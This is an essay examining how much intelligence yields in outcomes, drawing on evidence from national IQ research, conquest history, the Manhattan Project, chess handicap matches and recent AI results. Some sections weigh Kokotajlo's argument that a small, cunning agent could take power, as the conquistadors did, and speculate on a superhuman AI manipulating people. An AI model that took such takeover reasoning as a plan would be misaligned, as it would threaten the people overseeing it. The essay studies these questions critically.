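A person's income may be a poor measure of what their intelligence is worth to everyone else. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that Britain still gained a great deal from having many people like him. Patel takes the general idea from the economist Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average cognitive ability matters much more to its prosperity than an individual's ability does to their own income.

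Jones estimates that one extra IQ point raises a person's wages by about 1 per cent, while a country whose average is one point higher is about 6 per cent richer. He attributes the difference to spillovers, the benefits that one person's ability brings to others. In his view, people in higher-scoring groups save more, cooperate more and choose better policies. He reviewed experiments in which American students repeatedly chose between cooperating with a partner and cheating, and found that cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent more frequent for every extra 100 points in a university's average entrance test score. High-scoring universities also differ in wealth and culture, so test scores may not be the cause.

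Patel puts Jones's claim in terms of correlations, which he describes as modest for individuals and strong for nations. This comparison is weaker evidence of spillovers than it seems, because the correlation between national averages would tend to be higher even without them. Luck and personality have large effects on one person's income, but much of that variation cancels out in an average over millions of people. Jones's figures of 1 and 6 per cent avoid this problem, because averaging doesn't by itself make a country's gain per point larger than a person's. However, the higher average may not have caused the 6 per cent gain.

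Prosperity can also raise test scores, by improving schools, nutrition and health. In the Finnish military's records, the average result rose from 5.05 on the nine-band scale for men born in 1962 to 5.87 for men born around 1975. Each band is half a standard deviation wide, so the gain was worth about 6 IQ points in 13 years. Genes can't have changed that fast, so something in the way these men grew up must have raised their scores. If Finland's growing wealth was part of the cause, a comparison between rich and poor countries will count some of the effects of wealth as effects of intelligence.

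Much of the research on national IQ relies on figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen assembled from tests of very uneven quality, some given to small or unrepresentative groups. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues re-examined the figures for sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many samples with higher scores. A test that measures intelligence well in one country may also partly measure how familiar people are with tests when it is used in another.

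The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann avoid some of these problems by using international school tests in mathematics and science. Across 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, a country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, after adjusting for initial income and years of schooling. If the effect were causal, it would be very large, because a country that grows at 3 per cent a year for 40 years ends up with more than twice the income it would have had at 1 per cent.

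Hanushek and Woessmann tested whether skills learned at school raise earnings by looking at immigrants in the United States. Immigrants schooled in countries with high test scores earned more than those schooled in low-scoring ones. But among immigrants who went to school in America, the scores of their country of birth made little difference. This suggests that employers were paying for skills learned at school, not for some general advantage of coming from a rich country. It is good evidence that skills raise individual earnings, though it can't confirm the much larger effect on national growth.

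Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye questioned that larger effect in 2017. Hanushek and Woessmann had compared test scores and growth over largely the same decades, and many of the tests took place near the end of the period. When Komatsu and Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years, the relationship was much weaker. A better-educated population probably does help an economy grow, but these data don't show by how much. The tests also measure skills that schools can teach, which are only part of cognitive ability.

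### Why machines may be different

The modest correlations between intelligence and how well individuals fare don't show that a superhuman machine would gain only a modest advantage. A correlation depends on how much people vary in ability as well as on how much ability matters. In a race between cars with nearly identical engines, engine power is a poor predictor of who wins, because the drivers and tyres differ more. A car with ten times the power could still have a large advantage.

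These studies cover only the human range of intelligence, and the tests often can't distinguish between people at the top of it. The highest band on the Swedish military test contains the top 4 per cent of men, so a man at the 97th percentile gets the same score as the best in the country. IQ also only ranks people against one another. Nobody knows what it would mean for a machine to be 20 standard deviations above the human mean, so we can't predict its prospects by multiplying 20 by 0.3.

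The samples limit the conclusions too. The studies of job performance leave out everyone who wasn't hired, and most of the evidence on earnings and leaders comes from Nordic men who grew up with good schools and stable institutions. Those institutions turn ability into income by awarding degrees, enforcing contracts and protecting inventions. A machine might be unable to own property or hold office, and so lack some of the ways clever people benefit from their ability, but it might also find ways that no person has.

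The biggest difference between people and AI systems is that nobody can copy a clever person or make one think faster. Even the best surgeon can do only one operation at a time and needs to sleep. A reader who replied to Patel imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI system working towards the same goals. No study of individual careers can show what such a group would achieve. Jones's research on nations does concern the combined effects of many minds, but the benefits he describes come from different people learning to trust one another and trade. Copies might cooperate more easily than people do.

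## Have turning points in history depended on intelligence?

Studies of careers and nations describe fairly ordinary conditions, but arguments about AI often appeal to rare events in which a few people seem to have changed the world by outwitting or out-inventing everyone else. These events are evidence about the returns to intelligence only if they would have gone differently had the people involved been more or less clever but had the same weapons, money, allies and luck. Nobody can test this directly, but comparing similar cases sometimes helps.

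### Three conquests

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Just over two years later, he held the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

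In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these campaigns to argue that an AI system could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves, yet they won.

Kokotajlo thinks technology helped, but he doubts that it was enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, trained to use it, probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He also rejects the idea that all three men were exceptional commanders, because so much innate talent was unlikely to come from one small region at one time. He credits their better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. The Spanish had already conquered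 the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

On this account, the conquerors won partly because they knew things their opponents didn't, not because they were more intelligent. The Inca emperor Atahualpa let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised that he came in peace. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage 13 years earlier, but intelligence alone would not have given Atahualpa that news. One well-informed messenger from Mexico could have warned him.

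Kokotajlo applies the lesson to AI by suggesting that an advantage in intelligence might bring the same benefits as an advantage in experience. That may be partly true, since a very good reasoner might have guessed what Pizarro was planning. But the conquests don't test this idea, because nobody in them had one advantage without the other. Today's AI systems have some secondhand experience from reading about Cortés, but many of the people they would be up against have read about him too.

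### Disease, allies and weapons

Readers of the post objected that disease was the main reason the conquerors succeeded. One cited estimates that diseases from Europe and Africa killed 90 to 95 per cent of the native population of the Americas. He added that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that losing 90 per cent of its people would make an empire only about ten times weaker. He briefly added a caveat that small forces may win only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

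The reply about numbers assumes that an empire's strength is proportional to its population. In Peru, smallpox also destroyed the chain of command. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro captured him. Disease explains less of the early events in Mexico, where Cortés took the emperor hostage and then lost the capital before smallpox swept through the region.

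The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, emphasises the black and native allies who vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he attributes the outcome to a combination of five factors, including epidemic disease and disunity among native peoples. Kokotajlo's own figures for the final assault on the Aztec capital are consistent with Restall's emphasis on allies. About 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, making up roughly 1 per cent of the army. Many native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spanish played an important but secondary part.

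A huge coalition defeated the empire, and a small group within the coalition ended up in charge, so it is misleading to say that 500 men defeated an empire. That outcome is still remarkable, and Kokotajlo draws on it when he imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them. But because the Spaniards had so many allies, their small numbers are weaker evidence of what cunning can do without an army.

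The gap in weapons may also have been wider than Kokotajlo allows. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced steel armour, gunpowder or horses, and small groups of Spanish cavalry routed much larger Inca forces before the Incas grew used to fighting them. Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's best case against explanations based on disease, had less of an advantage, since some of his enemies had more cannons. But he had better ships and wanted ports he could reach by sea, not whole empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

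A less intelligent Cortés might well have died when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, so his intelligence probably mattered. But there is no sign that his side was more intelligent than the Aztecs, and there is plenty of evidence that the two sides differed in other ways. So although the conquests are good evidence that a small group can take power from a much larger one, we can learn very little from them about how much extra intelligence would help.

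### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb looks like a better test, because it depended on some of the best physicists in the world. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down what the United States spent on it up to the end of 1945:

| Site or activity | Main purpose | Cost in 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
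| Hanford | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly raw uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bomb | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | Research outside Los Alamos | $70 million | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water | Administration and a backup for the reactors | $64 million | 3% |

About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks Germany never came close to a bomb because it never began the industrial programme needed to build one. German physicists made mistakes, but their scientific understanding was not far behind that of the Allies.

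Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, used these figures in an autumn 2026 opinion essay for Bloomberg, which The Korea Times republished as *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He argues that hopes and fears about AI rest on an unspoken assumption that "intelligence is all you need". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Mukunda replies that the United States already tried this at Los Alamos, which accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost.

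Mukunda is right that the project needed more than intelligence, but Oppenheimer's remark is enough to establish that. The 4 per cent figure adds less than it seems to, partly because it leaves out most of the thinking. Chemists and engineers also had to solve hard problems at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and Wellerstein counts the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering among the hardest parts of the project.

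More importantly, an input's share of the cost doesn't show how much depends on it. Suppose that output Y depends on scientific work S and everything else K according to a standard economic formula:

Y = S^0.04 × K^0.96

If the project spends its money efficiently, scientific work accounts for 4 per cent of the cost. Halving or doubling that work changes output by less than 3 per cent, but with no scientific work at all, output is zero. If instead the inputs can't replace each other at all, as with a lock and its key, halving the scientific work halves the output, however little the scientists cost. A 4 per cent share of the cost is compatible with both cases, so we can't infer from it whether more or better physicists would have helped.

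Mukunda also gives a counterexample. In 1903, the American scientist Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights, who were bicycle mechanics, succeeded after testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda uses the story to argue that intelligence needs quick feedback, but it also shows that a well-tested good idea can beat much larger resources. The Wrights could build their aeroplane in a workshop, without the kind of industrial plant needed to produce enough plutonium.

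### French cities and the Encyclopédie

The industrial revolution changed the world more than any single invention or conquest. For a long time, economic historians thought education had little to do with its start. Britain industrialised first although few of its people had much schooling. Most Scandinavians could read by 1800, but their countries fell behind.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, suspected that averages hid the importance of a small, scientifically minded elite. To locate that elite, they used sales of the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge. One of its publishers had secretly kept a list of subscriptions to a 1777–79 edition, including 7,081 in France. The set cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages, so the middle class could afford it but most workers couldn't.

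Between 1750 and 1850, the population of cities with subscribers grew by 0.51 log points on average (about 67 per cent), compared with 0.26 (about 30 per cent) for cities without subscribers. Larger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, but comparing cities of similar size hardly changed the gap. Cities with more subscribers per head also grew faster than those with fewer. Neither literacy nor sales of other books predicted growth, although more literate areas tended to be richer.

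Subscribers were often rich, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer tested whether their money mattered more than their knowledge. They counted noble families and found that their presence predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. They also looked at a survey of 14,000 firms from the 1840s. Firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive in industries where technology was changing quickly, but not in older industries. One would expect this if scientific knowledge helped owners choose and run new machines.

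The study is strong evidence that knowledge mattered, but it doesn't measure cognitive ability. A subscription shows that the buyer was interested in science and could afford the encyclopedia. Many of the same places had scientific societies before 1750, and some had long-established, large communities of Huguenots, French Protestants who valued education highly and whom the state kept out of many careers. Nothing suggests that people in these cities were born cleverer than people in nearby towns. In a later thesis, Rosenberger concludes that the supply of encyclopedias caused cities to grow. If so, the gains came partly from giving people access to what others had already worked out, which is closer to cumulative culture than to individual brilliance.

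Other explanations of the industrial revolution stress coal, wages or institutions. Britain had plenty of cheap coal, and its high wages made it worthwhile to replace workers with machines. Its political and legal institutions may also have protected investors better. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that distance from a coal field didn't predict the growth of French cities. Cities with more Encyclopédie subscribers per person grew faster both before and after the French Revolution, under very different institutions.

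These checks make it less likely that coal or institutions explain the differences between French cities. They can't explain why Britain led France, because a comparison within one country leaves out most of the differences between countries. France may have been ahead in scientific theory, yet it ended up about a generation behind. More than 10,000 British artisans worked in France in the early nineteenth century, many of them engineers and mechanics whose skills French entrepreneurs couldn't get from books.

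The timing is perhaps the most useful finding for judging the returns to intelligence. Between 1700 and 1750, cities that would later have many subscribers did not grow faster than others by a statistically significant margin. They seem to have had scientific elites already, but there was little new industrial technology for those elites to adopt. Their knowledge became much more valuable once that technology arrived.

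### Can one leader change a country's growth?

Historians have long argued about whether individuals matter to the course of history. Thomas Carlyle thought that great men made history, while Leo Tolstoy thought that leaders merely took credit for events beyond their control. A simple comparison of economic growth under different leaders can't settle this, because a bad economy can bring down a leader.

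*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. But the variance of the change in growth from the five years before a death to the five years after was 31 per cent larger than expected.

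This figure can be turned into an estimate of how much leaders matter. Let σ be the normal year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, T the five years on each side of the death, and J the ratio of the observed variance to the expected one, 1.31. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

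That is a large effect for one person. Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in 1986. But the effect comes from autocracies, where Jones and Olken estimate it at 2.1 percentage points. They detected none in democracies, perhaps because parliaments and parties limit what leaders can do, or because successive leaders tend to be alike.

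Jones and Olken use "quality" to mean whatever about a leader made growth higher or lower, and they infer it from the growth itself, so it isn't a measure of intelligence. Machel's successor moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels, which may reflect different beliefs, changed circumstances or better judgement. The study is good evidence that one person with enough authority can change the course of a country, but it can't show that a more intelligent leader would change it for the better, or that an intelligent adviser without authority would change it at all.

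### Dividing the credit

When an outcome needed several things at once, there may be no answer to how much of it was due to intelligence. The Manhattan Project would have produced no bombs if it had lacked either its physicists or its industrial plants, so each seems to deserve all the credit. Those shares add up to 200 per cent, and no calculation can determine how to divide the credit between them.

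People often credit whoever has the best-known story. Wellerstein suggests that the atomic bomb became famous as a feat of physics partly because the physics was the easiest part to declassify. The official account left out most of the engineering, which was harder and more secret. Similarly, the Spanish version of the conquest of Mexico became far better known than the version told by their allies, who did most of the fighting. Both stories probably make a few clever people look more decisive than they were.

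Measuring the returns to intelligence doesn't require dividing credit for an outcome between intelligence and other inputs, but the returns depend on those inputs. Better physicists would have helped Germany little without an industrial programme, just as scientific knowledge did little for the growth of French cities before there were new machines to adopt. An estimate from one period or country may therefore be badly wrong for another.

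Like the studies of careers, these cases involve only human minds. A much more capable mind might be limited by the same shortages or might find ways around them.

The Manhattan Project offers a small example of finding a way around a shortage. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a simple but wasteful design. After the first test of the more efficient plutonium bomb in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium into several bombs of the newer type, which would have produced more weapons without another enrichment plant. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would have delayed the bomb.

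## What limits the value of intelligence beyond the human range?

Human brains are unlikely to be as intelligent as a mind can get, because they evolved under tight constraints. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain runs on about 20 watts. Nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster. A computer can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as a city. These comparisons exaggerate the machine's advantage, since the brain makes up for slow signals by doing a vast number of things at once. Still, they suggest that minds could be much more capable than ours.

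Machines could also do far more thinking than people without being any cleverer. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies that can work separately or together. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years' worth of human thinking every year.

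The value of intelligence beyond the human range depends on the task. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even an unlimited mind would do it badly. People who disagree about superhuman AI often disagree about how many important tasks are that hard, and whether they will stay that hard.

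### What thinking has to wait for

Amodei thinks we should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the way economists ask about the returns to labour or land. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back even a very capable AI:

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow and people take time to reply, however fast a machine thinks.
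2. The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
4. People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and a reluctance to change their habits.
5. The laws of physics set absolute limits, for example on how much computation a given amount of energy allows.

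A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs, and AI does the thinking s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes half of a project's time and AI does it 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. Even if thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, the project goes only about nine times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

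Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. For a single project, thinking would have to take up about 91 per cent of the time, which is implausible for laboratory work. But the formula assumes that the experiments stay the same and that nobody starts more projects. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year because extra teams can't shorten the wait for any one result.

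Amodei offers suggestive evidence that biology lacks clever people, and not just money or time. The same few researchers often make several major discoveries, and some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. However, a researcher who makes one discovery also attracts money and talented students, which makes a second discovery more likely even if the researcher is not unusually clever.

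Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time. It might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator sooner. One reader, in a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks he still concedes too much. The reader asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable when AI would put more intellectual labour into them than our whole civilisation has spent on any topic. That is a good reason not to treat the limits as permanent, but it doesn't show how long it would take to get past them, which Amodei's forecast depends on.

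### Ten experiments or a thousand

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a stronger version of the point about experiments in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He rejects the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve scientific problems just by thinking about them, as in a scenario where a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by courier and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly replies that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

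*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a better mind could run them faster, run more at once and choose more useful ones. It suggests that such a mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. It also lists inventions that people could have made long before they did. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon flight was in 1783.

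Examples like the balloon show that ingenuity is sometimes the bottleneck, but they don't show how often. A balloon seems obvious to anyone who has seen one, and ideas that had to wait for a better instrument are harder to notice.

The figures of ten and a thousand are speculative, but a saving on that scale is possible in principle. Suppose a disease has 1,000 equally likely explanations, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the explanations one at a time may take 999 experiments, while experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations would find the right one in ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities in half. Even when they do, no amount of intelligence can reliably pick out one explanation from 1,000 with fewer than ten yes-or-no answers. To do better, a researcher must rule out some explanations from existing knowledge or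 find an experiment that reveals more than a yes or a no. So better experimental design can bring very large returns at first and then almost none.

In a Bloomberg essay republished by The Korea Times, Mukunda argues that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields provide plenty of data and quick, clear feedback. A cancer researcher may wait years for a result, and intelligence can raise the share of experiments that succeed without shortening that wait. He adds that people will use AI first where feedback is best, so the remaining problems will be those where AI is worth less. This is a good reason to expect returns to fall as the easier problems run out. But better measuring instruments can speed up feedback in a slow field, and most of the major biology discoveries Amodei cites are of this kind.

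### Chaos and the weather

Some things may be impossible to predict even with excellent data. Heninger and Johnson base this claim on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. In their example, forecasters can predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days their simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year.

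Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the error starts at e₀ and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(E / e₀) days

Measurements 1,000 times more accurate would add 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20 days. Adding another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the originals. The returns to better measurement are therefore logarithmic, which means that each equal gain in time requires multiplying accuracy by the same factor.

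In the real atmosphere, the returns are even smaller than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate, but errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a single thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. More accurate measurements mostly add information about smaller features, which becomes useless sooner. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that the gains could shrink so quickly that their total is finite. In a common model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest feature that forecasters can measure gives them only about 63 per cent as much extra time as the last. If the first halving gave them five days, all the halvings together would give them less than 14, however intelligent the forecasters were.

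Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably also makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superhuman AI would find it harder to control a person precisely over a long period. This argument is more speculative than the one about weather, because they can show only that single neurons and small networks sometimes behave chaotically. Manipulation also doesn't always require precise prediction. For example, a fraudster who writes to thousands of people doesn't need to know which of them will reply.

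In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader replied that a capable AI would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A farmer who can't forecast next month's frost can build a greenhouse. Frequent corrections can also take the place of prediction. Mukunda points out that the Wright brothers knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright through constant small adjustments. A pilot who reacts quickly to gusts doesn't need to predict them, and machines are good at reacting quickly. Correction works much less well for actions whose effects appear years later, when it may be too late to fix them.

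People can also easily place the limit too close to what humans can already do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made sceptical predictions about AI's future in forecasting and persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will, and cites the history of chess as a parallel.

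### Chess without a queen

In chess, we can measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources by having the stronger player start with a piece missing. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself, and enthusiasts have adapted it to play with such handicaps. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports its matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The project's posts *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) give results against other strong players. Bullet games allow each side about a minute, blitz games a few minutes and classical games more than an hour.

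| What the program gave up | Speed | Opponent | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drew the match |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 20–14 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Classical | 17 Jerusalem club players and masters | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

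Xiong, a grandmaster, was the only person to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, although masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at its slower setting. These results are remarkable because most strong players would resign at once if they lost a queen for a knight against someone of equal strength.

Part of the program's advantage in fast games comes from its opponents' lack of time. Giving up a rook, it performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical chess. A player rated about 600 points above an opponent would expect to score about 97 per cent. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess, giving up a rook makes for a fair match against a player rated about 2400, and giving up a knight makes for one against a player rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster. In a 2025 classical match in which the program gave up a knight,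 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading 4–3 with one game left, according to a forum thread that includes posts by Blass (2025).

The program wins by making positions so complicated that people make mistakes. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that at these odds, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and the program may even have to sacrifice more pawns to do it. In Jerusalem, nobody given an extra rook beat it unless a computer judged their play at least 97 per cent accurate. The value of the program's skill therefore depends on how often its opponents make serious mistakes, because one who never did would always win with an extra rook, however clever the program became.

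A game like chess favours intelligence in ways that the real world doesn't. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules never change. A human playing against a program can't ask for help, bring on another queen, postpone the game or switch off the computer. The program can also easily practise millions of times and learn the result of every game, whereas nobody can practise a war or a business takeover that often.

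Heylighen adds that so many things interact in open environments that no physical computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes. That is true, but it doesn't set a limit near the human level. No computer can examine every possible chess game either, yet programs play very well by examining a small selection of them. An open world may even give the more intelligent side more options, such as finding allies or avoiding the contest. Chess clearly shows that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a large disadvantage in resources when the contest suits the skill.

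### Does ability in mathematics carry over?

A chess program's skill is useless for almost anything but chess. The same might be true, to a lesser degree, of systems that excel at mathematics and coding. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson observes that people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult things well, so a country might do well to choose people for important jobs by mathematical ability. But a country that trained people mainly in mathematics and sold their services as consultants would not get rich, because the world needs few mathematical consultants. Hanson asks which of these cases is more like an AI system with superhuman ability in a few areas.

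The answer depends partly on what makes some people smarter than others. Smarter people may have a few general methods of learning that work for everything, or they may have better brains that apply the same large collection of inherited, specific skills faster and more reliably. Hanson thinks better brains are the more likely explanation. He concludes that a machine with superhuman ability in mathematics and coding would not learn most other tasks much faster, and would take decades to spread through much of the economy. He recalls that this was one of his main disagreements with Yudkowsky.

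An essay on Edge takes a more extreme position, proposing an "iron law of intelligence" according to which a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. On this view, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and a mind becomes more intelligent only by adding many specialised programs. Today's language models are evidence against the strong form of this law, since the same basic training method has produced models that translate, write code and prove theorems. They are consistent with a weaker form, because developers still train them on huge amounts of material from each field.

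Even if Hanson is right about human brains, his conclusion about machines may not follow. Language models have already learned from written text some of the specific skills he thinks a machine would lack, at least for desk jobs that people have written about at length.

Hanson supports his view by noting that AI has made little headway in most jobs, and that total spending on software engineers' wages hasn't noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. One reader replied that the benefits of coding agents had been obvious to many engineers for only about a year, so most firms had not yet been through an annual review or hiring round. Another pointed out that colleagues might reject excellent AI-written code because they had no time to understand it. AI could therefore have a general ability that doesn't yet show up in jobs or wages because adoption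 is slow. A more direct test would be to train a system intensively in mathematics and coding, then measure how much less practice it needs than other systems to become good at an unrelated job.

### A theorem and a laboratory

AI's most striking mathematical result so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for showing whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presents an AI-generated proof that the flow can break down. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the fluid in the proof starts at rest. A smooth external force then creates a shrinking vortex, where the speed grows without limit in finite time while the total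 energy stays finite.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This fairly closely matches Amodei's picture of many fast copies working together, though the task didn't require waiting for the outside world.

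In the days after the announcement, International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Slow acceptance is normal because the institute requires a two-year wait after publication. The Lean version makes an error in the reasoning much less likely, but experts still have to confirm that the computer checked the statement the institute asked about. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved versions C and D of the problem. These versions allow an external force, so the proof doesn't settle whether a fluid could break down without one.

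Laboratory work has given less impressive results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models available in mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

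Four people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so the difference means very little. Language models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of their users succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but this difference could also be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

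The proof and the laboratory trial differ in too many ways to show that AI is far more useful in mathematics than in a laboratory. The models in the trial were about a year older than the one that produced the proof. The trial also measured how much AI helped inexperienced people, not what AI could do by directing experts or robots. And the trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with a substantial benefit.

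Wrong information also contributed to the participants' failures, along with clumsy hands and slow-growing cells. In the DNA assembly task, the language models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A more capable model could avoid those mistakes without any change to the laboratory. Human reasoning ability seemed to matter too, since people in the internet group who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

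## Does greater intelligence bring power?

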